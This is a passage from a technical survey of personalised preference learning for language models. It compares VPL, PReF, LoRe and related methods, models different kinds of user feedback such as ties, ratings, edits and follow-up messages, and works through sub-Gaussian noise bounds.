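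Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, drop the linear form altogether. In their method, VPL, an encoder network reads a few of the user's labelled pairs and outputs a normal distribution over a latent vector, a list of numbers with no set meaning. A second network takes a response and a vector drawn from that distribution, and returns a reward. Training makes this quantity as large as possible:

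expected log-probability of the user's choices − distance of the user's distribution from the prior.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It stops the encoder from placing a user far from the typical user unless the answers justify it. For a new user, the encoder computes the distribution from the answers in a single pass, without any fitting. The width of the distribution indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

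VPL can represent tastes that no weighted sum of a few functions would capture, because the second network can combine the response and the vector in any way. But the user's vector no longer consists of weights, so software that steers text toward a weighted sum of rewards cannot use it directly. The encoder must also learn to interpret sets of answers, which seems to limit what it gains from large sets. Bose and colleagues found that the latent vectors hardly changed as they supplied more examples.

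(Poddar and colleagues also had to deal with scale. The learned reward differences can be far larger for one user than for another, which disrupts the training of a language model on many users' rewards at once. They replaced the raw rewards with the output of a pairwise classifier, which has fixed bounds.)

### PReF with simulated and real users

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the three approaches on simulated users. They listed seven attributes with opposite ends, such as verbose or concise and humorous or serious, and created 84 users, one for each possible pair of traits from different attributes. GPT-4o played each user and chose one response from each of the same 100 pairs, which it had written to show contrasting traits. The table shows the scores for users who were not in the training data, by the number of answers each had given. The margins of error are about two points.

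| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. Shenfeld and colleagues call them AUC in the text, which measures how well a model's predictions separate the pairs where the user picked the first response from those where the user picked the second. In the table's caption, they call them win rates of tailored responses over untailored ones. Only a win rate would show that users got better responses. On either measure, 50% means no benefit, the methods rank the same, and PReF kept improving between 10 and 20 answers while VPL did not.

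The test suited PReF because each user's taste was a sum of two traits, and new users had new combinations of traits that had all appeared in training. Even so, sharing features across users greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. A reward model trained on one user's answers alone needed more than 500 comparisons to do as well as PReF, about 25 times as many as PReF needed.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the simulated PRISM choices to compare PReF with asking users to describe their preferences. PRISM's participants had each written the instructions they would give a language model. A language model playing the participant chose responses generated with those instructions over untailored ones 62% of the time. It chose PReF's responses over untailored ones 77% of the time after five answers and 80% after ten. People may be poor at describing their own tastes, or the model generating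 the responses may have followed the instructions poorly.

The trial with people used features learned from the 84 simulated users. The 28 volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each saw two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned the volunteer's vector from the first 15 prompts, which it chose to be informative, and the other 15 were used to test the vector. The volunteers did not know about the switch. Each test compared GPT-4o's default response with a tailored one. GPT-4o revised the default in many styles, and PReF picked the revision with the highest reward for that volunteer.

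The tailored responses' 67% win rate has a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%, which excludes 50%, so the volunteers did prefer these responses. In the chart of individual results, which covers only 25 participants, some preferred the tailored responses almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the seven attributes didn't include anything they cared about. It is unclear how much of the overall preference came from the personal vectors, because the trial had no responses tailored to somebody else's vector. If most of these scientists happened to like, say, concise and confident prose, one revision style for all of them might have done nearly as well.

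GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models have a different default style, so PReF's margin today may differ from the 67%.

### What followed in 2026

PReF and LoRe fit a single vector separately for each user, and a vector fitted to three answers looks as certain as one fitted to three hundred. Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorisation keeps the weighted sum of base functions but describes each user by a normal distribution, as VPL does.

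An encoder turns each of the user's answers into an estimate with its own variance, and the method averages these estimates, weighting each by one over its variance. If one answer suggests a value of 1.0 with variance 1, and another suggests 0 with variance 4, the weights are 1 and 0.25. The combined estimate is 0.8, and its variance, one over the sum of the weights, is also 0.8. Each base function has a normal distribution in the same space, learned during training. The closer a user's distribution is to a base function's, in both location and width, the larger the user's weight on that function. The user's weights on the base functions are all positive and add up to 1, so LoRe's restriction applies here too.

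The method then moves its predictions closer to 50% when the base functions disagree. Suppose a user has equal weights on two functions, and one scores response A 2 points above B while the other scores B 1 point above A. The average gap is 0.5 in favour of A, which without the adjustment would give a 62% chance of the user picking A. The variance of the two gaps around their average is 2.25, so the method divides the average by √(1 + π × 2.25/8) = 1.37, which lowers the prediction to 59%.

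This correction measures how mixed the user's tastes are, not how little the system knows about them. A user whose hundreds of answers show that she values two things equally gets the same discount as a new user whose weights are equal for lack of evidence. The width of the user's distribution does reflect the number of answers, but it affects predictions only through the weights. A bandit's exploration bonus would have to use that width rather than the correction.

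On PRISM, the predictions are nonetheless better calibrated than those of a pooled model, meaning that events predicted with 70% probability happen closer to 70% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On a set of Reddit summaries with 150 training examples per person, the gap rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2. Lee and colleagues did not report calibration for PReF or LoRe, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on PRISM comes from modelling uncertainty and how much from personalising at all.

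Their accuracy figures are hard on the earlier methods. On PersonalLLM with the most diverse users, they got these results with a small language model:

| Method | Users from training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 95.6% | 95.1% |

PReF fitted the users it had trained on very well but did much worse on new users, which suggests overfitting. This matters because new users would benefit most from a shared basis. However, the comparison may have disadvantaged PReF. The users were constructed with non-negative weights, while PReF also allows negative weights and so has many more possible wrong solutions. Researchers also rarely tune an existing method they re-run as much as their own new one.

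Cai and colleagues handle new users by learning a good starting point. Their method gives every user the same initial weights, then adjusts them with one small step toward the user's own answers. During training, it checks how well the adjusted weights predict the user's other answers and changes both the starting point and the base functions to make the step work better, with extra emphasis on the users it predicts worst. On PRISM's real votes, it predicted 64.9% of choices correctly, against 64.4% for a pooled model using the same embeddings. Accuracy fell by almost two points when they fitted each user's weights independently. They also found little benefit from more than two base functions, whereas the simulated PRISM users supported six. About six conversations per person are too few to identify many dimensions of taste, even if people have them.

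### How varied the users must be

A basis can contain only dimensions that the training users' feedback gives some information about. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a version of this idea for a system that learns the features and the user vectors while it collects choices. The system's regret is the reward that would be lost by giving each user the response that the current estimate ranks first, even if the system shows a different one.

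Let G be the average of θθᵀ over the users. Let g(x,y) be the difference between the features in some wrong model and the true ones. Then

gᵀGg = average of (θ·g)² over the users,

which is how much the error changes people's rewards, squared and averaged. Consider only wrong models whose user vectors are within a distance r of the true ones, and whose top choices would still cost users at least some fixed amount of reward. Let D be the smallest average value of gᵀGg among them, over all the possible truths, as r shrinks to zero. Kang proves that

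- if D > 0, a simple learner's regret stays below a constant, however many rounds T it runs;
- if D = 0, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class is at least c·log T for large T, with c a positive constant.

Bounded regret is attainable if and only if the users' vectors span the reward directions that can change someone's best response. The class consists of learners that keep sampling every response the original language model might produce. If G has full rank, meaning that the users' vectors span all J dimensions, then D is positive and bounded regret is attainable.

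A population of people like Ines and Paul fails the simpler test, whatever its size. Their vectors are exact opposites, so both give the same θθᵀ, and G is

| | Detail | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1 | −0.5 |
| Formality | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Its determinant is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. An error in the features along the direction (0.5, 1.0) changes neither person's rewards, so their choices can't reveal it. Adding Mei is enough to fix this, because the same error changes her reward by 1.25. A system can therefore learn less from two groups that disagree about everything than from three people who disagree in different ways.

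The bad case of the theorem may never occur, because D > 0 seems to follow from Kang's other assumptions. Kang assumes that every best response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin, and that the candidate models form a closed and bounded family. If an error in the features changes nobody's reward, it changes nobody's best response. Given the margin, an error that barely changes the rewards can't change the best response either. Kang derives a companion result, for data collected in advance, from those assumptions without mentioning diversity.

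Diversity matters more clearly for people who arrive later, whom the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes a fixed set of users. A basis learned from Ines and Paul has one dimension, the one they disagree about. If detail and formality vary equally and independently across responses, the best weight for Mei on that dimension is zero. The model would then give each response in a pair a 50% chance of being the one she prefers, and more answers from her wouldn't improve its predictions.

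The users were diverse enough in all of Kang's simulations, so the simulations don't answer the question. With ten users and ten dimensions, regret levelled off as predicted, but slowly. In one run the last wrong top choice came at round 102,781, and in another at round 379,720.

### Why several people should judge the same pair

Suppose Ines picks response A over response B and nobody else judges that pair. A might be better for everyone, or Ines might have unusual tastes. The model can fit her choice either way, by adjusting the pair's features or her vector. If Paul judges the same pair and repeatedly picks B, the difference must come from their preferences.

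Few datasets contain such overlaps. Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem "ill-posed" without them, which is why they relied so heavily on simulated users. PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so they judged different responses. To make the dataset usable, the researchers had GPT-4o simulate the choices of 50 participants on each of 2,262 response pairs. The roughly 110,000 resulting choices fill about 3% of the full table of participants and pairs.

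Users don't have to judge exactly the same pairs when the features come from a network that reads the text, because two different pairs that both set a long response against a short one then act almost like a single column. LoRe relies on this, and Bose and colleagues trained it on PRISM's original votes. But differences between people can be confused with differences between their questions. If only physicists ask about physics, and they pick the longer answers, their choices could reflect the subject as much as the person. Kang's theorem avoids this by assuming that every user draws prompts from the same distribution.

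After filtering, the Reddit summaries cover just 40 annotators with around 4,000 judgements each, whereas PRISM has many more annotators with far fewer judgements each. Forty people may be too few to show the range of human taste, and the instructions they were given may have narrowed that range further. An annotator who follows a rubric faithfully judges by its criteria rather than their own, and Chen and colleagues argue that datasets built on rigid rubrics "wash away" the differences between people.

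*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses indirect connections between users to learn their preferences when few have judged the same responses. It builds a network that links each user to the responses they judged, with separate kinds of link for liked and rejected ones. Information passes along these links, so Ines's vector can draw on the judgments of a user who shares no responses with her, as long as both share some with a third person. For a newcomer, the method averages the vectors of nearby users, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices match the newcomer's answers.

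One of their tests had 10,000 simulated users who each judged 8 of 25,993 pairs. Any two users had only a 0.25% chance of sharing a pair, but each user still shared one with about 25 others, and was linked through them to several hundred more. The method predicted choices better than VPL and PAL did. However, the users fell into only two or four groups, with identical tastes within each group, so one user's choices often predicted a neighbour's perfectly. The method also needs some overlap in what users judge to form chains between them. No two people judged the same response in PRISM's original votes, so no users would be linked.

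## Turning choices, ratings and remarks into data

Once the features are fixed, the system has to learn θ from one user's feedback. The user may pick, score, complain about or rewrite responses. Each kind of feedback needs an observation equation, which gives the probability of the user's action for any θ. If the equation is wrong, a quirk of the feedback can show up in the estimate of θ as if it were a preference.

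### Choices, ties and "both bad"

For a pairwise comparison, this is the Bradley–Terry model, σ(θ·z), in which a constant added to every reward cancels out. Ines's rewards of 0.7 for A and −0.1 for B predict the same choices as 5.7 and 4.9, or −4.3 and −5.1. Comparisons can therefore show which response she likes best, but not whether she likes any of them. This is enough for a system that only ranks candidates, but not for one that has to decide whether to show its best candidate or try again.

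Many voters also decline to pick a winner. Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 18.7% are ties and 17.0% are "both are bad". *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which ranks models from Arena votes, counts a tie as half a win for each side and drops the "both are bad" votes.

Half a win each means that a tie adds ½ log σ(θ·z) + ½ log σ(−θ·z) to the log-likelihood. This is largest when θ·z = 0, so each tie pulls the estimated gap toward zero. Ten ties have exactly the same effect as five wins for each side, although a user who always finds two responses equal is not much like one who keeps changing her mind. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an older model, by Rao and Kupper, that gives ties a probability of their own:

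P(A) = σ(θ·z − δ), P(B) = σ(−θ·z − δ), P(tie) = the remainder.

The margin δ sets how large a gap must be before the user reliably notices it. With δ = 0.5, Ines calls A and B a tie 21% of the time, but she calls a pair with a gap of 3 a tie only 5% of the time. If each user has their own δ, the model can fit a user who often reports ties without assigning them weak tastes.

A "both bad" vote is about the level of the rewards, not the gap between them. One way to model it is to add a third option, "neither", with a reward c of its own:

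P(neither) = e^c / (e^(θ·φ(A)) + e^(θ·φ(B)) + e^c).

With c = 1, Ines rejects both A and B 48% of the time. If both rewards rise by 2, she rejects them only 11% of the time, but A's share of her remaining votes stays at 69%. Dropping the "both bad" votes therefore loses the only information this kind of voting provides about the overall level of the rewards.

But the threshold c may change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* treats a "both are bad" vote as a sign that neither answer reached the voter's threshold. These votes have become more common. Changes in prompts, models and interface explain part of the rise, and the paper attributes the rest to voters becoming more demanding. If so, a user may reject a response today that they would have accepted last year, even though their θ is the same.

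A thumbs up has a similar problem. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models praise and punishment as a choice between what the system did and what the person expected it to do. In the notation used here, and leaving out a factor for how consistent the person is,

P(thumbs up) = σ(θ·φ − expected reward).

A user who gives a thumbs up is comparing the response with a standard that nobody recorded, and that standard rises as users get used to better responses.

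### Ratings

A rating does contain information about level, but on the user's own scale. A simple equation is

rating = b + a(θ·φ) + noise,

where b is the rating the user gives a response with zero reward, and a is how widely they spread their ratings. Bradley's tasters differed in exactly this way.

Leaving out b can reverse the sign of an estimated preference. Suppose Ines rates responses from 1 to 5 and on average gives 3 plus her reward, so A gets 3.7 and B gets 2.9. Fitting rating = θ·φ to these two averages gives the vector (3.7, 3.6), which implies that she strongly likes formality, although her true weight on it is −0.5. The error arises because, without b, the feature weights have to account for her usual score of 3.

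*A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection* uses the equation without b. Omitting b is harmless if developers first subtract each user's average from both the ratings and the features. The paper's simulations cannot show what happens without this step, because they include no people with their own rating habits.

The steps of a rating scale may also be uneven. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, to language models that rate texts. The model includes a severity for each rater and a threshold for each step of the scale. With a linear reward, it becomes

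log [P(k stars) / P(k − 1 stars)] = θ·φ − severity − τₖ.

The thresholds τₖ should increase with k, since "strongly agree" ought to require more than "agree". People's ratings do not always fit this order. In the hate-speech survey the paper uses, one question about genocide originally had five answers, but the survey's creators reduced them to two after finding that the thresholds did not work properly for human raters.

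A new user's first few ratings cannot determine a severity, four thresholds and a preference vector. Developers could estimate the thresholds from all users together and fit only the severity for each user. Even then, a harsh rater is hard to tell from someone who has not yet seen a response they like. If Ines gives each of ten formal responses 2 stars, the system has to show her some casual ones to distinguish harsh rating from a dislike of formality.

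### Questions about key terms

The system can also ask directly about a key term, such as "humorous tone". The usual equation is

answer = θ·φₖ + noise,

where φₖ is the key term's own feature vector. Zhang and colleagues compute it as a weighted average of the features of all the items linked to the term, so the expected answer is the average reward of those items. *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection* uses a text embedding of the term instead.

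Mathematically, one such answer is just one rating of an imaginary average response. It is useful because it measures a direction that no single response isolates. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two articles, one about a basketball game and one about basketball shoes. The articles' features may be far apart, so a system that learns only from clicks could need many of them to detect that a user likes basketball. A question can also distinguish between motives. Someone who reads a report of a game with LeBron James may be a fan of his or may only want the result.

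But averaging can make the system change weights that it shouldn't. Suppose two responses are linked to "textbook language", with detail and formality of (0.8, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.7). Their average is (0.5, 0.8), so the model predicts that Ines will answer 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is mildly favourable. Ines dislikes formality and says no. The system then lowers its estimates of her weights on both detail and formality, because the average response contained both.

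Comparing two key terms avoids this. Suppose "everyday language" averages (0.5, 0.2). The difference between the terms is (0, 0.6), so detail cancels out, and Ines should choose textbook language with probability σ(−0.3) = 43%. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (Zou, Zeng and Zuo, 2026) combines comparisons of this kind with ordinary ratings of items. Its method finds the single θ that maximizes the total log-probability of all the ratings and comparisons. This requires knowing the formula that turns a reward into an average rating. If a user's ratings are more spread out than the formula assumes, fitting the ratings alone would give a longer θ than fitting the comparisons alone, and the combined fit is a compromise between the two.

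All these methods also assume that the same θ determines a person's answers about key terms and their reactions to items. *Efficient Explorative Key-term Selection Strategies for Conversational Contextual Bandits* (2023) and *Leveraging the Power of Conversations* (2025) both state this assumption explicitly. It is open to doubt. Someone may sincerely ask for humour but keep picking the serious answer, and written instructions did worse than a few choices in Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated PRISM test.

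Zhang and colleagues' algorithm partly allows for this. It first fits a vector θ̃ to the key-term answers alone. It then fits θ to the ratings, with a penalty proportional to ‖θ − θ̃‖², so θ starts near the answers but enough ratings can override them. An algorithm that learns while it serves the user also has to decide when to ask, which is a separate problem.

### Ordinary conversation

In most conversations, nobody asks the user to judge the responses. The user writes "no, shorter", thanks the model, or moves on. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) presents VARS, a system that learns from such messages without retraining the language model.

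VARS first collects stated preferences. A small language model reads the last few turns and writes each preference it finds as a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". VARS stores each one on a memory card, with a short note and an embedding of the message in which the user expressed it. The model finds 97.5% of the preferences in test data, but only 37.7% of what it extracts is correct, so the later steps have many errors to filter out.

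When the user sends a new request, general preferences such as "always respond in Chinese" go straight into the prompt, up to a limit of ten. For the others, VARS finds the 64 cards closest to the request, and a ranking model scores how relevant each one is. VARS then adds a personal bonus:

score = relevance + (2 z_long + 5 z_short)·v.

Here v is the card's embedding, compressed to 256 numbers, and the two z vectors belong to the user. The three cards with the highest scores go into the prompt. The z vectors are similar to θ, but they weight cards instead of responses. A large value of z·v means that reminding the model of this card has tended to work well for this user.

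The user's next message provides the feedback. VARS searches it for keywords. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" count as −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" count for up to +1. If the new message is on a different topic, VARS shrinks the reward, because the message may have nothing to do with the previous response. Both vectors then change by

rate × gate × (reward − the user's usual reward) × (average v of the cards used − average v expected).

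The expected average covers all 64 candidates and gives more weight to those that score higher. The rate is 0.01 for the long-term vector and 0.05 for the short-term one. The short-term vector shrinks by a tenth each turn and resets to zero when a session ends, while the long-term vector is never reset.

The gate is a rough estimate of how much the choice of cards affected the outcome. Suppose the user writes "Incorrect, redo this". If a relevant card was already in the prompt, the language model probably caused the error, and the gate is 0.2. If none of the retrieved cards resembled the request, the gate is 0.9, and the vectors move 4.5 times as far.

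Hao and colleagues tested VARS on mathematics and programming tasks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated 60 users, each with about 43 preferences, and wrote a complaint when a response violated any of them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked on the tasks with each user over 60 sessions of at most ten turns. The table leaves out two variants, one that put the full history in the prompt and one that put in every card. Both solved fewer tasks than the system with no memory.

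| Method | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | User's tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |
| Written summary after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
| Cards without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |

Compared with the written summaries, the gain in tasks solved could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The reductions in timeouts and in the user's typing have p-values of 0.046 and 0.021, but these come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, so the reduction in timeouts would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

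The last row should show what the vectors contribute, since the system is otherwise the same. The difference in timeouts is very large, but the long-term vectors seem too small to explain it. After 60 sessions, their average length was 0.0033. If the cards' embeddings have a length of about 1, as is common, the long-term bonus is below 0.01 on a log-probability scale, enough to reorder only cards that were almost tied. The short-term vector would have to account for most of the effect. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini and 150 sessions per version, removing both vectors raised timeouts only from 10.7% to 14.0%, a difference of five sessions. The long-term vectors also carried little information about which users were similar, as the rank correlation between two users' shared preferences and the similarity of their vectors was 0.04.

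The keyword classifier is another weak point. "Incorrect" may refer to the user's own arithmetic, and people often say thanks for answers they then ignore. A user who gives up sends no further message, so the worst responses may generate no feedback at all. Hao and colleagues recomputed the vectors from logged conversations with different keyword lists. Removing half of the negative keywords changed nothing, presumably because those words never changed a reward. Adding noisy keywords doubled the length of the long-term vectors and left their direction largely unrelated to the original (a cosine similarity of 0.18). Real users probably complain in more varied words than a simulator following a profile, so the classifier should do worse with them. A language model could classify the messages instead. The one Hao and colleagues tried agreed with GPT-based judges 83% to 92% of the time, but they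 have not yet tested how it affects the vectors.

### Edits

A user who rewrites a response shows the system both a version she rejected and one she accepts. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a correction as a choice among all the changes the person could have made. A simpler equation treats it as a pairwise comparison that the edited version y′ won against the original y:

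P(y′ over y) = σ(θ·(φ(x,y′) − φ(x,y))).

An unedited response is weaker evidence. It may be just what the user wanted, or the flaws may not have been worth fixing.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, an early framework for learning from edits to a language model's text. It measures the user's effort as the number of tokens she inserts, deletes or replaces, with the aim of keeping the total low. The paper's algorithm, CIPHER, learns a written description of the user's preferences instead of a vector. After a substantial edit, a language model guesses the preference that explains it, and CIPHER stores the guess with the context. For a new document, CIPHER retrieves the guesses from the most similar contexts, merges them and adds the result to the prompt.

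GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the type of document, with bullet points preferred for Wikipedia pages, for example, and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. Its summaries still needed five times as much editing as those from an agent that knew the true preferences. For summaries, learning a single preference for all documents was worse than learning nothing, because a style that suited one type of document had to be edited out of the others.

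*PREDICT* (2024) criticises the preferences in this test because some, such as "skillful foreshadowing", hardly affect the text, and the preferences for four of the five summary types include brevity in some form. The test also had only three human editors, who edited 20 summaries and changed about twice as much in CIPHER's as in those written with the true preferences (211 tokens against 98). Gao and colleagues had assigned them these preferences, so their edits don't show how people act on their own tastes.

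Counting tokens is also a crude measure of the effort behind an edit. Deleting a long paragraph takes a second and counts as a hundred tokens, while finding and correcting one wrong date may take ten minutes and count as one. Correcting a date is also not a matter of taste, so a system that attributes every edit to a preference may infer one the user doesn't have.

### Asking before acting

Recent systems ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request before acting on it. In terms of θ, the question "hot or cold drinks?" compares two key terms, although these systems store the answer as text. Their tests mostly involve robots and shopping, where a wrong guess has worse consequences than a badly styled paragraph.

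In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built PAHF, an agent that keeps notes on each user. If the notes don't make clear what the user wants, it asks a question. It then acts, and revises the notes if the user corrects it. The researchers trained it with simulated users, tested it without feedback, changed the users' tastes, and repeated the training and testing. The table shows the percentage of test tasks it got right.

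| Feedback during training | Household, original tastes | Household, new tastes | Shopping, original tastes | Shopping, new tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, an agent that only asked questions ended up performing worse than one with no notes after users' tastes changed. Its notes seemed to cover every request, so it stopped asking. Users can correct an agent even when it does not notice that it lacks information. Adding questions to corrections raised final scores by at most 3.4 points, and the questions mainly prevented early mistakes, when the notes were still empty.

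In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) present CLIPR, a system that turns a user's answers into a short list of rules, such as "always serve drinks cold". It asks only about properties that vary among the available options and that the conversation has not yet settled. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR's rules led to the right choice in 84% of familiar kitchen tasks, compared with 70% for a method that kept the raw conversation and 61% for CIPHER. On unfamiliar tasks, CLIPR led the raw-conversation method by only two percentage points. Participants also found that CLIPR took less effort than CIPHER. The study used the same fixed preference profile for every method, so it measures how well each method recovered known preferences more than how well people can report their own.

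CLIPR accepts a new rule only if it does at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions. The check suits users whose tastes are stable, as Hyk and Saisubramanian assume. If a user's tastes changed, as in the test of PAHF, earlier decisions would count against the correct new rule.

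| Feedback | Equation | What it identifies | Effort for the user | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | P(A) = σ(θ·z) | Differences in reward | Reading two responses | Forces a choice between equals |
| Tie | P(tie) = 1 − σ(θ·z − δ) − σ(−θ·z − δ) | A small difference | Reading two responses | Some users call ties more readily |
| "Both bad" | P(neither) = e^c / (e^(θ·φ(A)) + e^(θ·φ(B)) + e^c) | Level relative to c | Reading two responses | Standards rise over time |
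| Thumbs up or down | P(up) = σ(θ·φ − expected reward) | Level relative to expectations | One click | Expectations change |
| Rating | b + a(θ·φ) + noise | Level on the user's own scale | Reading one response and scoring it | Harsh or lenient scoring |
| Answer about a key term | θ·φₖ + noise | Average reward of the linked responses | A short answer | Stated tastes may differ from choices |
| Comparison of key terms, or clarifying question | σ(θ·(φₖ − φₖ′)) | Difference between two averages | A short answer, but an interruption | Stated tastes may differ from choices |
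| Edit | σ(θ·(φ(x,y′) − φ(x,y))) | A direction of improvement | High, though often part of the user's own work | Mixes errors with tastes, and misses flaws not worth fixing |
| Follow-up message | None for θ; a reward from −1 to 1 adjusts z | Roughly whether the last response went well | None | Misread keywords, politeness, users who leave |

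## What the sub-Gaussian noise assumption says and requires

Each observation equation predicts an average, and a user's actual answer differs from it by the noise η. A theorem can guarantee that an estimate of the user's vector is close to the truth only if it limits η, usually by assuming that η is sub-Gaussian, which makes extreme values rare. Clicks and star ratings have a fixed range, so they meet this condition automatically, and the assumption only requires that the model predict the right average.

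### The definition

Noise η is R-sub-Gaussian if, given everything that happened before the answer,

E[exp(sη)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every number s.

*Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) uses this form for a learner that chooses its own questions. E is the average over the answers the user might give. "Everything that happened before" includes all earlier questions and answers, and the responses now on the screen.

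The exponential magnifies large values. With s = 5, it turns η = 1 into 148 and η = 2 into about 22,000, so the average stays small only if large values of η are very rare. When s is negative, the same applies to large negative values of η. The right-hand side is exactly the average for a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean zero and standard deviation R, which is why the noise is called sub-Gaussian.

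We can check the condition with R = 1/2 for Ines and the heat pump pair, where η is 0.31 if she picks A and −0.69 if she picks B. At s = 2 the average is 0.69e^0.62 + 0.31e^−1.38 = 1.36, and at s = −2 it is 1.60. The limit is e^0.5 = 1.65 in both cases.

### What follows from it

The noise must average zero. For s close to zero, the left side is roughly 1 + s·E[η] + s²E[η²]/2 and the right side is roughly 1 + s²R²/2. If E[η] were not zero, we could choose s with the same sign as E[η] and small enough that the positive term s·E[η] outweighed the s² terms, and the inequality would fail. With E[η] = 0, comparing the s² terms gives E[η²] ≤ R², so the variance is at most R².

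The tail bound takes one more step. For positive s, η is at least u exactly when exp(sη) is at least exp(su). A positive quantity with average m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c, so

P(η ≥ u) ≤ exp(s²R²/2 − su).

The best choice of s is u/R², which gives exp(−u²/2R²). Doing the same for the negative side doubles the bound:

P(|η| ≥ u) ≤ 2exp(−u²/2R²).

With R = 1, the probability that the noise is 3 or more in absolute value is at most 2.2%. For standard normal noise, the actual probability is 0.27%, so the bound can be loose.

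R can be much larger than the standard deviation of the noise. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggest thinking of R² as the variance of the noise, which is a fair guide when the noise is normal. But if a user picks the first response 99% of the time, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, while the smallest R that satisfies the definition is 0.33. R is larger because the rare answer is 0.99 away from the prediction, or ten standard deviations.

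The definition allows many kinds of noise. The noise doesn't have to be normal, and in a choice between two responses it takes only two values. Its distribution can also change from one question to the next. For example, its variance is 0.25 when the user is equally likely to pick either response and about 0.05 when she picks one of them 95% of the time. The answers don't have to be independent either. Ines may become more erratic after her twentieth comparison, as long as her errors still average zero. However, if she tends to pick the second response because she picked the first one last time, her previous answer predicts the direction of her next error, and the condition fails.

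### Why clicks and ratings qualify

Hoeffding's lemma states that noise is R-sub-Gaussian if it has mean zero and always lies in an interval of width 2R. The lemma applies to any feedback with a lowest and a highest possible value.

To prove that zero-mean noise η confined to an interval of width 2R is R-sub-Gaussian, let ψ(s) be the logarithm of E[exp(sη)]. Then ψ(0) = 0, and the slope of ψ at zero is the mean of η, which is also zero. The second derivative of ψ at any s is the variance of η after reweighting its possible values in proportion to exp(sη). The reweighted values still lie in the interval, so their variance is at most R², the largest possible for any variable in an interval of that width. Since ψ has zero value and slope at s = 0 and its second derivative is at most R² everywhere, ψ(s) never exceeds s²R²/2.

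To apply the lemma, we need the width of the noise's range. The noise is the feedback minus the model's prediction, which is fixed once the responses are shown. Subtracting a fixed number shifts the possible values without changing how far apart they are, so the noise's range is as wide as the feedback's.

| Feedback | Values | Width | R | Rescaling for a theorem with R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
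| Choice | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1/2 | None needed |
| Thumb | −1 or 1 | 2 | 1 | None needed |
| Rating | 1 to 5 | 4 | 2 | Divide by 2 |

It is easy to choose a larger R than necessary. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) code a choice between two sequences of actions as −1/2 or 1/2. The prediction can be anywhere between those values, so they place the noise between −1 and 1 and conclude that R is at most 1. This is correct, but for any given pair the two possible values of the noise are exactly 1 apart, so R = 1/2 also works. The number of answers a guarantee requires grows with R², so using R = 1 makes that number look four times as large.

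Many theorems fix R at 1 to keep the formulas short. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, do so for people who score each of several answers to a question. With d features and n rounds of feedback, the squared error of their predictions is at most a constant times (d² + d log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ratings from 1 to 5, a developer would have to halve the ratings before using this result. The vector then halves as well, because θ·φ now predicts half a rating. Converting the predictions back to stars doubles the error and so quadruples the squared error. (For people who rank the answers, Mukherjee and colleagues instead use a formula for the probability of each ranking, which already determines the noise.)

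*A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection* fits one θ to several kinds of feedback. A system that does this has to rescale all of them by the same factor. If a developer halved the ratings but not the answers about key terms, no single θ could fit both.

### How many answers an estimate needs

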